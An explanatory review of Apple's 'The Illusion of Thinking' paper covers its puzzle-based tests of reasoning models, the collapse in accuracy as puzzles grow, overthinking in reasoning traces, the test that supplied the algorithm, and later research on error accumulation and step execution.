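# Reasoning traces and the supplied-algorithm test in "The Illusion of Thinking" (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025)

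## What did the study test, and how?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, studies how AI reasoning models behave as a problem gets bigger. The six authors, all working at Apple at the time, gave the models four logic puzzles that can be set at any size from trivial to enormous, and used a program to check every move the models proposed. Past a certain size, accuracy fell to about zero. They also recorded where correct solutions appeared in the models' written working and where the first mistake fell in each failed answer. In a separate test, they supplied the solution method in the prompt.

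A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The model writes the trace in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses its earlier tokens to produce each new one. In 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), researchers found that ordinary language models gave better answers to easy logic and maths problems when the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or simply told them to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to write out its reasoning. InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the gains are mainly in coding, mathematics and science. It is disputed whether a trace accurately describes the computation inside the model, so the word "thinking"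 in this literature is best read as a label for the text.

### The authors and the paper

Shojaee and Mirzadeh are equal first authors. Shojaee did the work during an internship. Mirzadeh has been a senior machine learning research engineer at Apple since May 2023. The other four authors are Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues had already asked in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) whether rising scores on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths questions, meant language models were getting better at mathematical reasoning.

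The first version of *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared in June 2025 and drew heavy criticism. Shojaee and colleagues later revised the paper and presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in December 2025. The differences between the versions affect some of the findings.

### Why puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues began with ordinary maths tests but could not interpret the results. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, models with and without a reasoning trace did about equally well with the same token budget. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. These differences may have arisen because longer reasoning helps more on harder problems, or because the older questions had leaked into the training data, which would help both kinds of model and hide the difference between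 them. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which the researchers took as a hint of leakage.

A puzzle with adjustable size avoids part of this difficulty. The experimenter can increase the problem size, N, without changing the rules, and a short program can check any answer exactly. Models may still have seen the puzzles in training, since Tower of Hanoi in particular is a textbook exercise.

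### The four puzzles

**Tower of Hanoi** has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move lifts the top disk off one peg and sets it down on another, and no disk may ever rest on one smaller than itself. The prompt numbers the disks from 1 (smallest) upwards and the pegs 0, 1 and 2, and asks for each move in the form [disk, from, to]. The solution for three disks takes seven moves:

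| Move | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| [1, 0, 2] | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| [2, 0, 1] | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 1] | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| [3, 0, 2] | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| [1, 1, 0] | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| [2, 1, 2] | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| [1, 0, 2] | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

The first three moves shift the two smaller disks out of the way, the fourth moves the largest, and the last three put the smaller disks back on top of it. The same method works for any number of disks, N. The top N − 1 disks go to the spare peg, the largest goes to the target peg, and the N − 1 disks then go on top of it. If T(N) is the number of moves, then T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, and since T(1) = 1, T(N) = 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, from 31 for five disks to 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

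**Checker Jumping** uses a single row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue on the right and one empty square between them. The goal is to make the two colours change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward over one checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. The minimum is (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves, because every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides. Ten checkers of each colour therefore need 120 moves, while ten disks in Tower of Hanoi need more than a thousand.

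**River Crossing** is a variant of the missionaries-and-cannibals problem. N actors and their N agents must cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs and three people when there are more, and it cannot cross empty. Two pairs need five crossings and three pairs need eleven. The number of crossings grows roughly in proportion to N.

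**Blocks World** starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks, with a third space free. The player moves one top block at a time and must take both stacks apart to build a single stack that alternates between their blocks. Here too the minimum number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

These formulas measure the length of an answer, which is only one kind of difficulty. Someone who knows the Tower of Hanoi algorithm can produce hundreds of moves without making a real choice, while a short River Crossing answer may need some search. "The Illusion of Thinking" uses N mainly to track a model's performance within one puzzle, and the revised text warns against using it to rank puzzles against each other.

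### Models and scoring

Most of the experiments compare pairs of models built on the same base. One pair is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. The other is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The authors chose these reasoning models because both show their traces. OpenAI hides the traces of o3-mini, so that model (at medium and high effort settings) appears only in the analyses of accuracy, the number of thinking tokens and the position of the first error. The authors also tested a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and they added another pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, for the conference version.

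Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al. generated 25 answers from each model for each puzzle at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. They analyzed only the answers that followed the requested format. The models had no tools, so they had to write out every move themselves and could not write and run a program instead.

A separate simulator for each puzzle then replayed the answer. For Tower of Hanoi, it checked at each move that the peg numbers were valid, that the source peg held a disk, that the named disk was on top, and that it would not land on a smaller one. It then compared the final position with the goal. An answer could be longer than the shortest solution, but it had to reach the goal without any illegal moves, so an answer with 254 of 255 moves right scored the same as one with none right. For failed answers, the simulator also recorded the first illegal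 move, which gives a finer measure than the score. The authors ran the same simulators on the complete move lists in the traces.

All-or-nothing scoring makes long answers fragile, and part of that fragility might come from randomness in how language models choose tokens. Shojaee and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in each choice, so an unlucky choice becomes likely over hundreds of moves. In the revised paper, they therefore repeated the DeepSeek-R1 runs at temperature zero, which removes the randomness. Accuracy still collapsed. In Tower of Hanoi, it collapsed at eight disks, where the ordinary runs had scored 18.2% before collapsing at nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks, compared with thirty in the ordinary runs. The paper describes the collapse points as roughly the same, which is generous for Blocks World, but the runs are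 evidence against random sampling as the main cause.

### Three ranges of difficulty, then collapse

On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a larger puzzle size.

A reasoning model uses many more tokens on each attempt than an ordinary model. For a fairer comparison, "The Illusion of Thinking" also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded when both models had the same total number of tokens. The ordinary model could then make more attempts. It still did worse on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model failed on large ones at every total tested.

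As N rose, the reasoning models at first wrote longer traces. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although the puzzles were still getting harder and most runs were well below the token limit. The decline was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first version of the paper described it as consistent across all three main reasoning models, but the revision calls it common to most of the experiments.

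They read the decline as a basic limit on how far reasoning of this kind can scale. The measurement is solid enough, but the interpretation goes well beyond it, because we cannot tell from token counts alone why a trace ends early. A model might stop because nothing it has tried is working, or because it learned in training to abbreviate very long answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), a critical reply, favours the second explanation and says the models have some awareness of their own output limits.

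### What the authors changed after criticism

One of that reply's two authors credits Claude Opus, a language model, with most of the writing. The reply's best-known objections are that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers could not fit into the space available and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

Arithmetic supports part of the first objection. Each move is written as three numbers with brackets and commas, which takes roughly ten tokens. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, around five times the limit. Thirteen disks need about 82,000 tokens, which is still too many, while twelve need about 41,000 and fit. So the zeros at the largest sizes in the first version are not evidence about reasoning. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse itself, because DeepSeek-R1 had already reached zero by nine disks, where the full answer is 511 moves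 and takes perhaps 5,000 tokens, leaving ample room for working.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited Tower of Hanoi to twelve disks and River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, the size at which the puzzle becomes unsolvable with a three-person boat. They had originally tested supplying the solution algorithm only on Tower of Hanoi, and they added a second test on Checker Jumping. In a new appendix, they respond to the main criticisms, including the complaint that the models should have had tools. With a code interpreter, any of these models could have printed a Tower of Hanoi solution using a few lines of code, but that would have tested whether the model could recall the program, and the researchers wanted to know whether it could carry out the steps.

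Shojaee and colleagues also toned down some of the language. The original abstract, still on Apple's website, ends with the words "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities". The revised abstract omits "crucial" and "true". They kept the central claims that accuracy collapses and that traces shorten near the collapse. They also acknowledge that four puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning, and that for most of the experiments they could reach the models only through a company's interface, with no view of the models' internal states.

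### The age of the models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all date from early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them several times. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. Bubeck has an obvious interest in saying so, and the article gives no new puzzle scores. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the Apple team did find a real limit on how many steps a model can reliably follow, but he agrees that newer models have raised it, though unevenly. The puzzle sizes at which the 2025 models failed are therefore a poor guide to what current models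 can do.

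## Where in a reasoning trace do correct solutions appear?

On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote a correct solution early in its reasoning trace and then continued, sometimes trying wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it wrote wrong solutions first and reached a correct one late. At sizes where its accuracy had collapsed, its traces contained no correct solution. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that reasoning models waste effort on easy problems and cannot recover from early mistakes on hard ones. Other research supports the first conclusion well, although their method of counting solutions probably exaggerates the pattern. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker.

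### How the authors found the solutions

The analysis covers all four puzzles but only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. The prompts told the model to write out the complete list of moves whenever it explored a possible solution in its thinking. A program then processed each trace:

1. Pattern matching picked out every piece of text that looked like a list of moves.
2. The program removed any comments, put the moves into a standard format and discarded matches that were not valid lists.
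3. It recorded where each list appeared, in tokens, and divided that by the length of the trace, so that 0 is the beginning and 1 is the end.
4. If the same list appeared several times in one trace, the program kept only the first.
5. The puzzle simulator marked each remaining list right or wrong, by the same rules as a final answer.

An intermediate solution is therefore a complete attempt at the puzzle. A partial list of moves does not count, and neither does a description of the remaining moves in words. "The Illusion of Thinking" counts tokens with a tokenizer that OpenAI built for its own models, so the counts for Claude are approximate, but this hardly matters because each position is a fraction of the trace's length.

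### What the charts show

"The Illusion of Thinking" plots each recorded solution by its position in the trace and the size of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, correct solutions tend to appear earlier in the trace than wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles they tend to appear later, and on the largest puzzles all the solutions are wrong.

A second chart, for Tower of Hanoi only, shows the accuracy of the move lists in each segment of the traces. With up to three or four disks, accuracy falls or oscillates as the trace goes on. With more disks, up to seven, it rises slightly. With eight or more, it stays near zero.

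"The Illusion of Thinking" calls the pattern on easy puzzles overthinking. On hard puzzles, according to the paper, the model often fixates on an early wrong answer and wastes the rest of its token budget. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that traces get shorter near the collapse, where the model leaves much of its budget unused.

### How the counting rules affect the result

Tower of Hanoi has exactly one shortest solution for each number of disks. Once the model has written it, the duplicate filter removes every repeat, so only a different list of moves can enter the chart later in the trace, and most others are wrong.

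Suppose that 25 traces for a three-disk puzzle all contain the correct solution near the start. In 22 of them the model only repeats it, and in the other three it also tries one wrong alternative near the end. If the program removes the repeats and accuracy is the share of recorded lists that are correct, accuracy falls from 100% in the first segment to zero in the last, even though 22 of the 25 traces never departed from the right answer. A falling line on this chart therefore doesn't measure how often the model strayed. The size of this effect in the real data depends on how many repeats the program removed.

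The filter also makes fixation hard to see. A model leaves one mark near the start of the trace whether it writes the same wrong list ten times or writes it once and spends the remaining tokens on something else.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a version of the critical reply discussed earlier, notes that models working on large puzzles tend to skip intermediate move lists and go straight to the final one. This is unsurprising, because a single list for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens. The final answers also failed, so the collapse is real. But we can learn little from the charts about what the model was doing in the trace. It might have been stating the general rule or working through part of the sequence.

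### The two-disk trace

The appendix includes a trace in which the model solves Tower of Hanoi with two disks. The model finds the correct three-move solution immediately, and Shojaee et al. label six later passages as repeats of it.

Some of the repetition in the appendix has an explanation. The first repeat is an ordinary check in which the model replays its moves. In the second, it quotes the goal from its prompt with the number of the bottom disk missing, notes an apparent typo, and considers whether only the small disk is supposed to end up on the third peg. It returns to the missing number in the fourth. In the fifth, it cites an instruction to find the minimum sequence of moves. In the sixth, it writes that it is overthinking and then derives the answer again.

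The Tower of Hanoi prompt printed in the same appendix has a complete goal line and no instruction about a minimum. Either the prompt for this run differed from the printed one or the model misquoted it. A different prompt seems more likely, since the model reproduces the same gap each time. If so, two of the six repeats were a sensible response to a confusing prompt, but the other four are harder to justify.

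As printed, this trace would add one mark to the paper's chart, for a correct solution near the start, because the filter would remove the repeats and the trace contains no incorrect list. The chart can only show new answers, so it would miss the overthinking in the paper's example, where the model repeats a correct one.

### Overthinking in maths problems

"Overthinking" originally referred to repetition. Six months before the Apple paper, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu et al., 2024) described overthinking as spending excessive computation on simple problems for little benefit. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview gave thirteen solutions. On average, reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens on this question as ordinary models did.

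Chen and colleagues also took QwQ's and DeepSeek-R1's responses to three sets of school maths problems and split each response into separate solutions. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time. Both models produced more solutions for easier problems. Chen and colleagues measured the waste by dividing the number of tokens up to the first correct answer by the total number in the response. In the thirteen-solution example, this gives 39 out of 901, or 4.3%.

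Repeating a right answer only wastes tokens, but a model that goes on to try wrong answers might end up choosing one of them. How often researchers find this depends a good deal on how they detect answers inside a trace.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked only at answers the model had written down. They used a second language model to find these answers, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426. Across eight reasoning models and five maths benchmarks, more than 90% of the passages between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

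Their method keeps repeats, which the Apple program discarded, but answers still appear in similar positions. The first answer came early on easy problems and later on hard ones. On medium-sized puzzles, though, Claude moved from wrong solutions to right ones more readily than these figures for maths would suggest. This may be because a model can check a list of moves against the rules in the prompt, but may have no similar way to tell that its answer to a maths problem is wrong.

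Repeated checking may be more useful in training than when the model answers. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces that stopped at the first answer or continued to the sixth. The longer traces raised accuracy by about four points, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

### Do models lose correct answers?

Other researchers interrupt the trace and make the model answer immediately. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this at every line break. They call overthinking "verbose" if the answer stays right and "harmful" if the model could have answered correctly earlier but ends up wrong. They mainly tested models that reason about images as well as text. Harmful overthinking affected 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with open answers, and they found it in text-only models too.

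Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, used a similar method on six open models. They cut each trace about every 256 tokens and generated sixteen answers from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and by the end of the trace accuracy had fallen by nine percentage points. The type of problem made a large difference:

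| Benchmark | Thinking tokens after the peak | Fall in accuracy from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |

These falls in accuracy probably overstate the damage. A model interrupted mid-trace may guess an answer it would never have given otherwise. Guan and colleagues also take the best of many cuts in each trace, and with only sixteen answers per cut, some cuts will look good by luck. Caldarella and colleagues argue that if luck were the main explanation, they would have found more harm in multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest, but they found less. This counts against luck as the whole explanation, but it does not show that the model had settled on the right answer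 before losing it. Kang's results suggest that a model seldom changes an answer it has written down. It may more often come close to the right answer before reaching a wrong one.

### Fixation and loops

The evidence that models get stuck on early mistakes is less direct. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when the first step of a trace points to a wrong answer, the final answer is likely to be wrong too. We would expect this if models fixated on early errors, but also if some questions were too hard for the model from beginning to end.

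Literal repetition is easier to measure. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 tasks that tend to send models into loops, including 100 on Tower of Hanoi. Across all the tasks, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 looped 62% of the time and QwQ-32B looped 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking on, looped about 5% of the time.

Some loops repeat digits and others repeat whole statements. Statement loops usually begin when the model cannot find a solution but keeps trying, and more and more of its sentences open with "But" or "Wait". Ideas start to repeat before the wording does. This is close to what Shojaee and colleagues mean by fixation. But only 0.3% of Claude Opus 4.1's runs ended in a loop of this kind, and Duan and colleagues did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so there is little support for explaining the Apple results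 this way.

### Does the trace reflect the computation?

Mirzadeh wrote to Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of language models, that judging by the models' thoughts, "their process is not logical and intelligent". Marcus quotes the message in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, where he also cites with approval Subbarao Kambhampati's work showing that traces do not always correspond to what a model actually does. These two arguments are in tension, because illogical text is weaker evidence of an illogical process if the text can differ from the underlying computation.

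There are good reasons to doubt that a trace matches the process that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models took their answer from a hint in the prompt, but the hint did not appear in the trace. It also cites evidence that traces are more reliable when the model needs to write out its working to get the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers who use traces as evidence to test whether the traces represent the model's decision process, for instance by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Shojaee and colleagues report no such test.

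In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and asked another language model to predict it from the text of the trace alone. On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of the trace, well before the other model could. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved at about the same rate over the course of the trace. Backtracking appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected a large change in the model's confidence, so a "wait" in a trace is often more than a stylistic habit.

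Much of the two-disk trace may therefore be text that did not help produce the answer. Long puzzles differ from the questions Boppana and colleagues used, which had four possible answers. A solution for eight disks has 255 moves, each of which depends on the position left by the last, so the model almost certainly needs to write them down as it goes. An illegal move in such a list is a real error, even if the commentary around it played no part in producing the answer.

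Trace length is also an uncertain guide to effort. Palod (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained models from scratch on the steps that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, takes to solve mazes. The number of steps measures each maze's difficulty exactly. On mazes unlike those in training, trace length was only loosely related to difficulty. Models trained only on mazes are very different from Claude, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer trace means a harder problem.

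### Do newer models still overthink?

The open models that researchers can examine still overthink simple questions. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested 33 models on easy and hard questions, and none consistently used the right amount of thinking. The reasoning models often spent hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions without doing any better. Guan and colleagues published their measurements in October 2026, but the six models they tested all date from 2025.

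None of these studies measures overthinking in the leading commercial models of late 2026, so the evidence for those models is mostly what their developers report. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* describes a system that lets the model skip thinking when a step would not benefit from it. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, writes that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes models less effective, but she gives no measurements. She also says that on routine work Anthropic's larger models spend extra tokens on checking, and that users can switch to a smaller model without losing quality.

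## Why did supplying the algorithm not prevent collapse?

When Shojaee and colleagues added a solution method to the prompt, accuracy still fell to zero at about the same puzzle sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, the most likely reason is that the models had already learned the method but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of moves. "The Illusion of Thinking" concludes that reasoning models are poor at following logical steps. Later experiments confirm that execution is a weak point. They also show that a model can get nearly every step right when it does one step at a time, so a failure in one long answer is weak evidence that it cannot follow the logic.

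### The supplied algorithm

For Tower of Hanoi, the authors appended pseudocode, a program in near-English, for the recursive method described earlier. It defines a procedure called Solve, which moves a single disk directly. For a taller stack, it calls itself twice, once before moving the largest disk and once after. For three disks going from peg 0 to peg 2, the calls unfold like this:

- Solve three disks, peg 0 to peg 2
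  - Solve two disks, peg 0 to peg 1: [1, 0, 2], [2, 0, 1], [1, 2, 1]
  - Move the largest disk: [3, 0, 2]
  - Solve two disks, peg 1 to peg 2: [1, 1, 0], [2, 1, 2], [1, 0, 2]

Each call to the algorithm adds one move of its own, so eight disks take 255 calls. The three pegs also change roles from call to call. A computer running the program keeps a record of the unfinished calls, but a language model without tools has to keep that record in its text or work it out again from the moves so far. The model was also free to ignore the algorithm, because the prompt's wording was that it "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad".

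Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al. expected supplying the algorithm to help a lot, because devising a solution should take much more computation than following one. They found no meaningful improvement, and they infer that the models are weak at checking and executing the steps of a strategy as well as at finding one.

Mirzadeh drew a stronger conclusion in the message to Marcus quoted earlier, calling the models' process "not logical and intelligent". With the algorithm in the prompt, Mirzadeh wrote, "all it has to do is follow the steps", yet performance did not improve at all. Mirzadeh added that the team was not arguing that models lack intelligence because they, unlike humans, have limits. But a logical process can still produce slips, so the supplied-algorithm test alone cannot establish Mirzadeh's conclusion.

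### Did the models need it?

For Tower of Hanoi, the pseudocode probably gave the models nothing new. In the two-disk trace discussed earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes that the puzzle is a classic with a well-known algorithm and later writes out the same recursion. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for fifteen disks. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could afford only a few trials.

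If the models already knew the algorithm, both versions of the Apple prompt tested only execution, so comparing them cannot show that following an algorithm is as hard for a model as discovering one. The comparison does help locate the failure, because a model that makes illegal moves even when given the algorithm is failing to execute it.

Shojaee and colleagues answered the familiarity objection with a second test, on Checker Jumping. Models seem to know this puzzle less well, so supplying an algorithm should help more if familiarity explains the first result. The second test also showed no meaningful improvement.

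The Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search and does not specify which move to make. The search goes through the board from left to right, tries every legal move, continues from the resulting position, and backs up after a dead end. With two checkers of each colour, the board starts as R R _ B B. The search first slides a red checker to give R _ R B B, then slides the other to give _ R R B B. Nothing can move now, so the model has to back up and try a blue jump instead. Larger boards have many more such dead ends. A model that follows these instructions still has to find the solution itself, although the test was supposed to remove that work.

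In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied a direct method that rejects any move leading to one of three losing patterns. One of these is an empty square followed by two red checkers that have not yet reached their final places, so the method immediately rules out the bad second move above. A prompt with this rule would have been a much better test of the claim in "The Illusion of Thinking".

### Output length, sampling and tools

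Lawsen thinks models abbreviate long answers. In someone else's replication of the Tower of Hanoi test, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic scorer would count that as a failure, even if the model could have gone on.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors come too early for output limits to explain them. With eight disks, the first failure typically comes around move 40 or 50 out of 255 (the paper gives both figures). A model that stopped early would leave an incomplete list of legal moves, but the simulator found illegal ones. Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. This might still matter indirectly if a model that expects a long answer skips the careful working that would have kept its moves correct.

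The Lua test does not settle the matter, because a Lua interpreter would be making the moves.

Other critics blamed random sampling, and "The Illusion of Thinking" answered with the temperature-zero runs described earlier. Temperature zero removes only the randomness, so if the model's most probable next token is wrong, it will write that token every time. Tower of Hanoi has one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs at temperature zero should give nearly the same answer, and a single bad move can take the score from 100% to zero. The paper also notes that models fail on puzzles with much shorter solutions, such as Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. That is a better argument against accumulated slips as the cause, although the models may have failed there because they never found a solution.

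The dispute over tools is mostly about what the experiment should measure. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, agree that the supplied-algorithm result shows a failure of execution, but they blame the rule against running code. In their sessions on River Crossing, OpenAI's o4-mini failed without tools on five pairs with a three-person boat, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved twenty pairs with a four-person boat after simulating its first plan and finding a mistake. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, failed at that size even with Python. Because they recorded only a few sessions, the results show that o4-mini can solve puzzles of this size with Python, but not how often it does.

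Shojaee and colleagues compare the complaint about banning tools to a student objecting to integrating by hand in an exam because software can do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The analogy is a fair defence of the ban, but it gives less support to their conclusion, because a teacher who found one slip in the fortieth line of a long calculation would not usually conclude that the student didn't understand integration at all.

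### How small errors add up

Simple arithmetic shows how much all-or-nothing scoring penalises long answers. Let p be the probability that a model gets any one move right, and suppose that p never changes. The chance of a perfect solution of T moves is then p^T. If p is 0.995, or one error in 200 moves, the chances are:

| Disks | Moves (T) | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
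| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple paper for leaving out such a baseline. Without one, a steep fall in accuracy can look like a lost ability even if the model makes mistakes at the same rate as before.

However, a constant error rate does not fit the Apple results. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "near-perfect" accuracy on five disks means 95%. That implies an error rate of about 0.17% per move, at which a model would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. But if the median first failure with eight disks is at move 45, the implied error rate is about 1.5%, at which a model would solve five disks only 62% of the time. These inputs are rough, but no single rate comes close to matching both results.

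An eight-disk solution is two seven-disk solutions with one move between them, so with a constant error rate, a model that solved seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight about 64% of the time. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at less than 80% for seven disks and close to zero for eight.

The first 127 moves of the eight-disk solution are the seven-disk solution with two pegs swapped. Claude usually solved seven disks correctly, but with eight it typically made an error within about the first fifty moves. The timing of these errors suggests that the model does not carry out the same procedure at both sizes. I think this is better evidence for the paper's view than the supplied-algorithm test.

 

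It does not tell us what changed: the model may simply do less working for a puzzle that it expects to be long.

### Later tests that supply the method

Four later studies gave models a method and measured how well they carried it out. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. The model then receives words from the dictionary, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total.

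Without a reasoning trace, most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested fell below 50% accuracy within fifteen turns. Earlier errors were part of the reason. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, models, including larger ones, became more likely to make new mistakes. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show this effect, even when all the earlier totals were wrong.

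Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Small gains in per-step accuracy can produce differences this large. A model that is 99% accurate at every step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, which rises to about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy.

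They conclude that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. Their task is easier than Tower of Hanoi in that a model can add the numbers in any order, whereas each move of a disk depends on the moves before it. Errors that lead to further errors also cannot fully explain the failures in the Apple study, because the first illegal move in an answer has no illegal move before it, although the trace may contain mistakes.

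In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that accuracy on Tower of Hanoi collapsed as the number of requested moves, c, grew, even though the prompt included a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. The rule uses the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and gave the disks random labels so that a memorised answer would not work.

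Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Small errors in attention build up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, which reflects the amount of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

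accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

This curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then drops quickly. If r is set to give 80% accuracy at 127 moves, the formula predicts 33% at 255, compared with 64% for a constant error rate. The 33% prediction is closer to the Apple results but still too high.

Raju and Netrapalli take their formula's good fit in their own tests as evidence that random errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, cause the collapse. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit for other reasons. Theirs failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the researchers made Gemini follow one fixed method, the formula fitted. A similar change of method might explain why Claude did so much worse with eight disks than with seven.

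Models can do much better when the task is divided into single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the new position. The system discarded overlong or badly formatted responses and repeated each call until one answer led every other by three votes.

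Voting worked well because the errors were rare and mostly independent. If the model is right 99.9% of the time and there is only one competing wrong answer, requiring a three-vote lead selects the wrong answer about once in a billion steps. The error rate per step also stayed about the same when Meyerson and colleagues added disks, so the individual moves of a large puzzle are no harder than those of a small one. However, an outside program, rather than the model, passed on the position and counted the votes. Splitting the puzzle may not be enough by itself. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team that split it into sub-tasks still saw performance collapse at eight disks.

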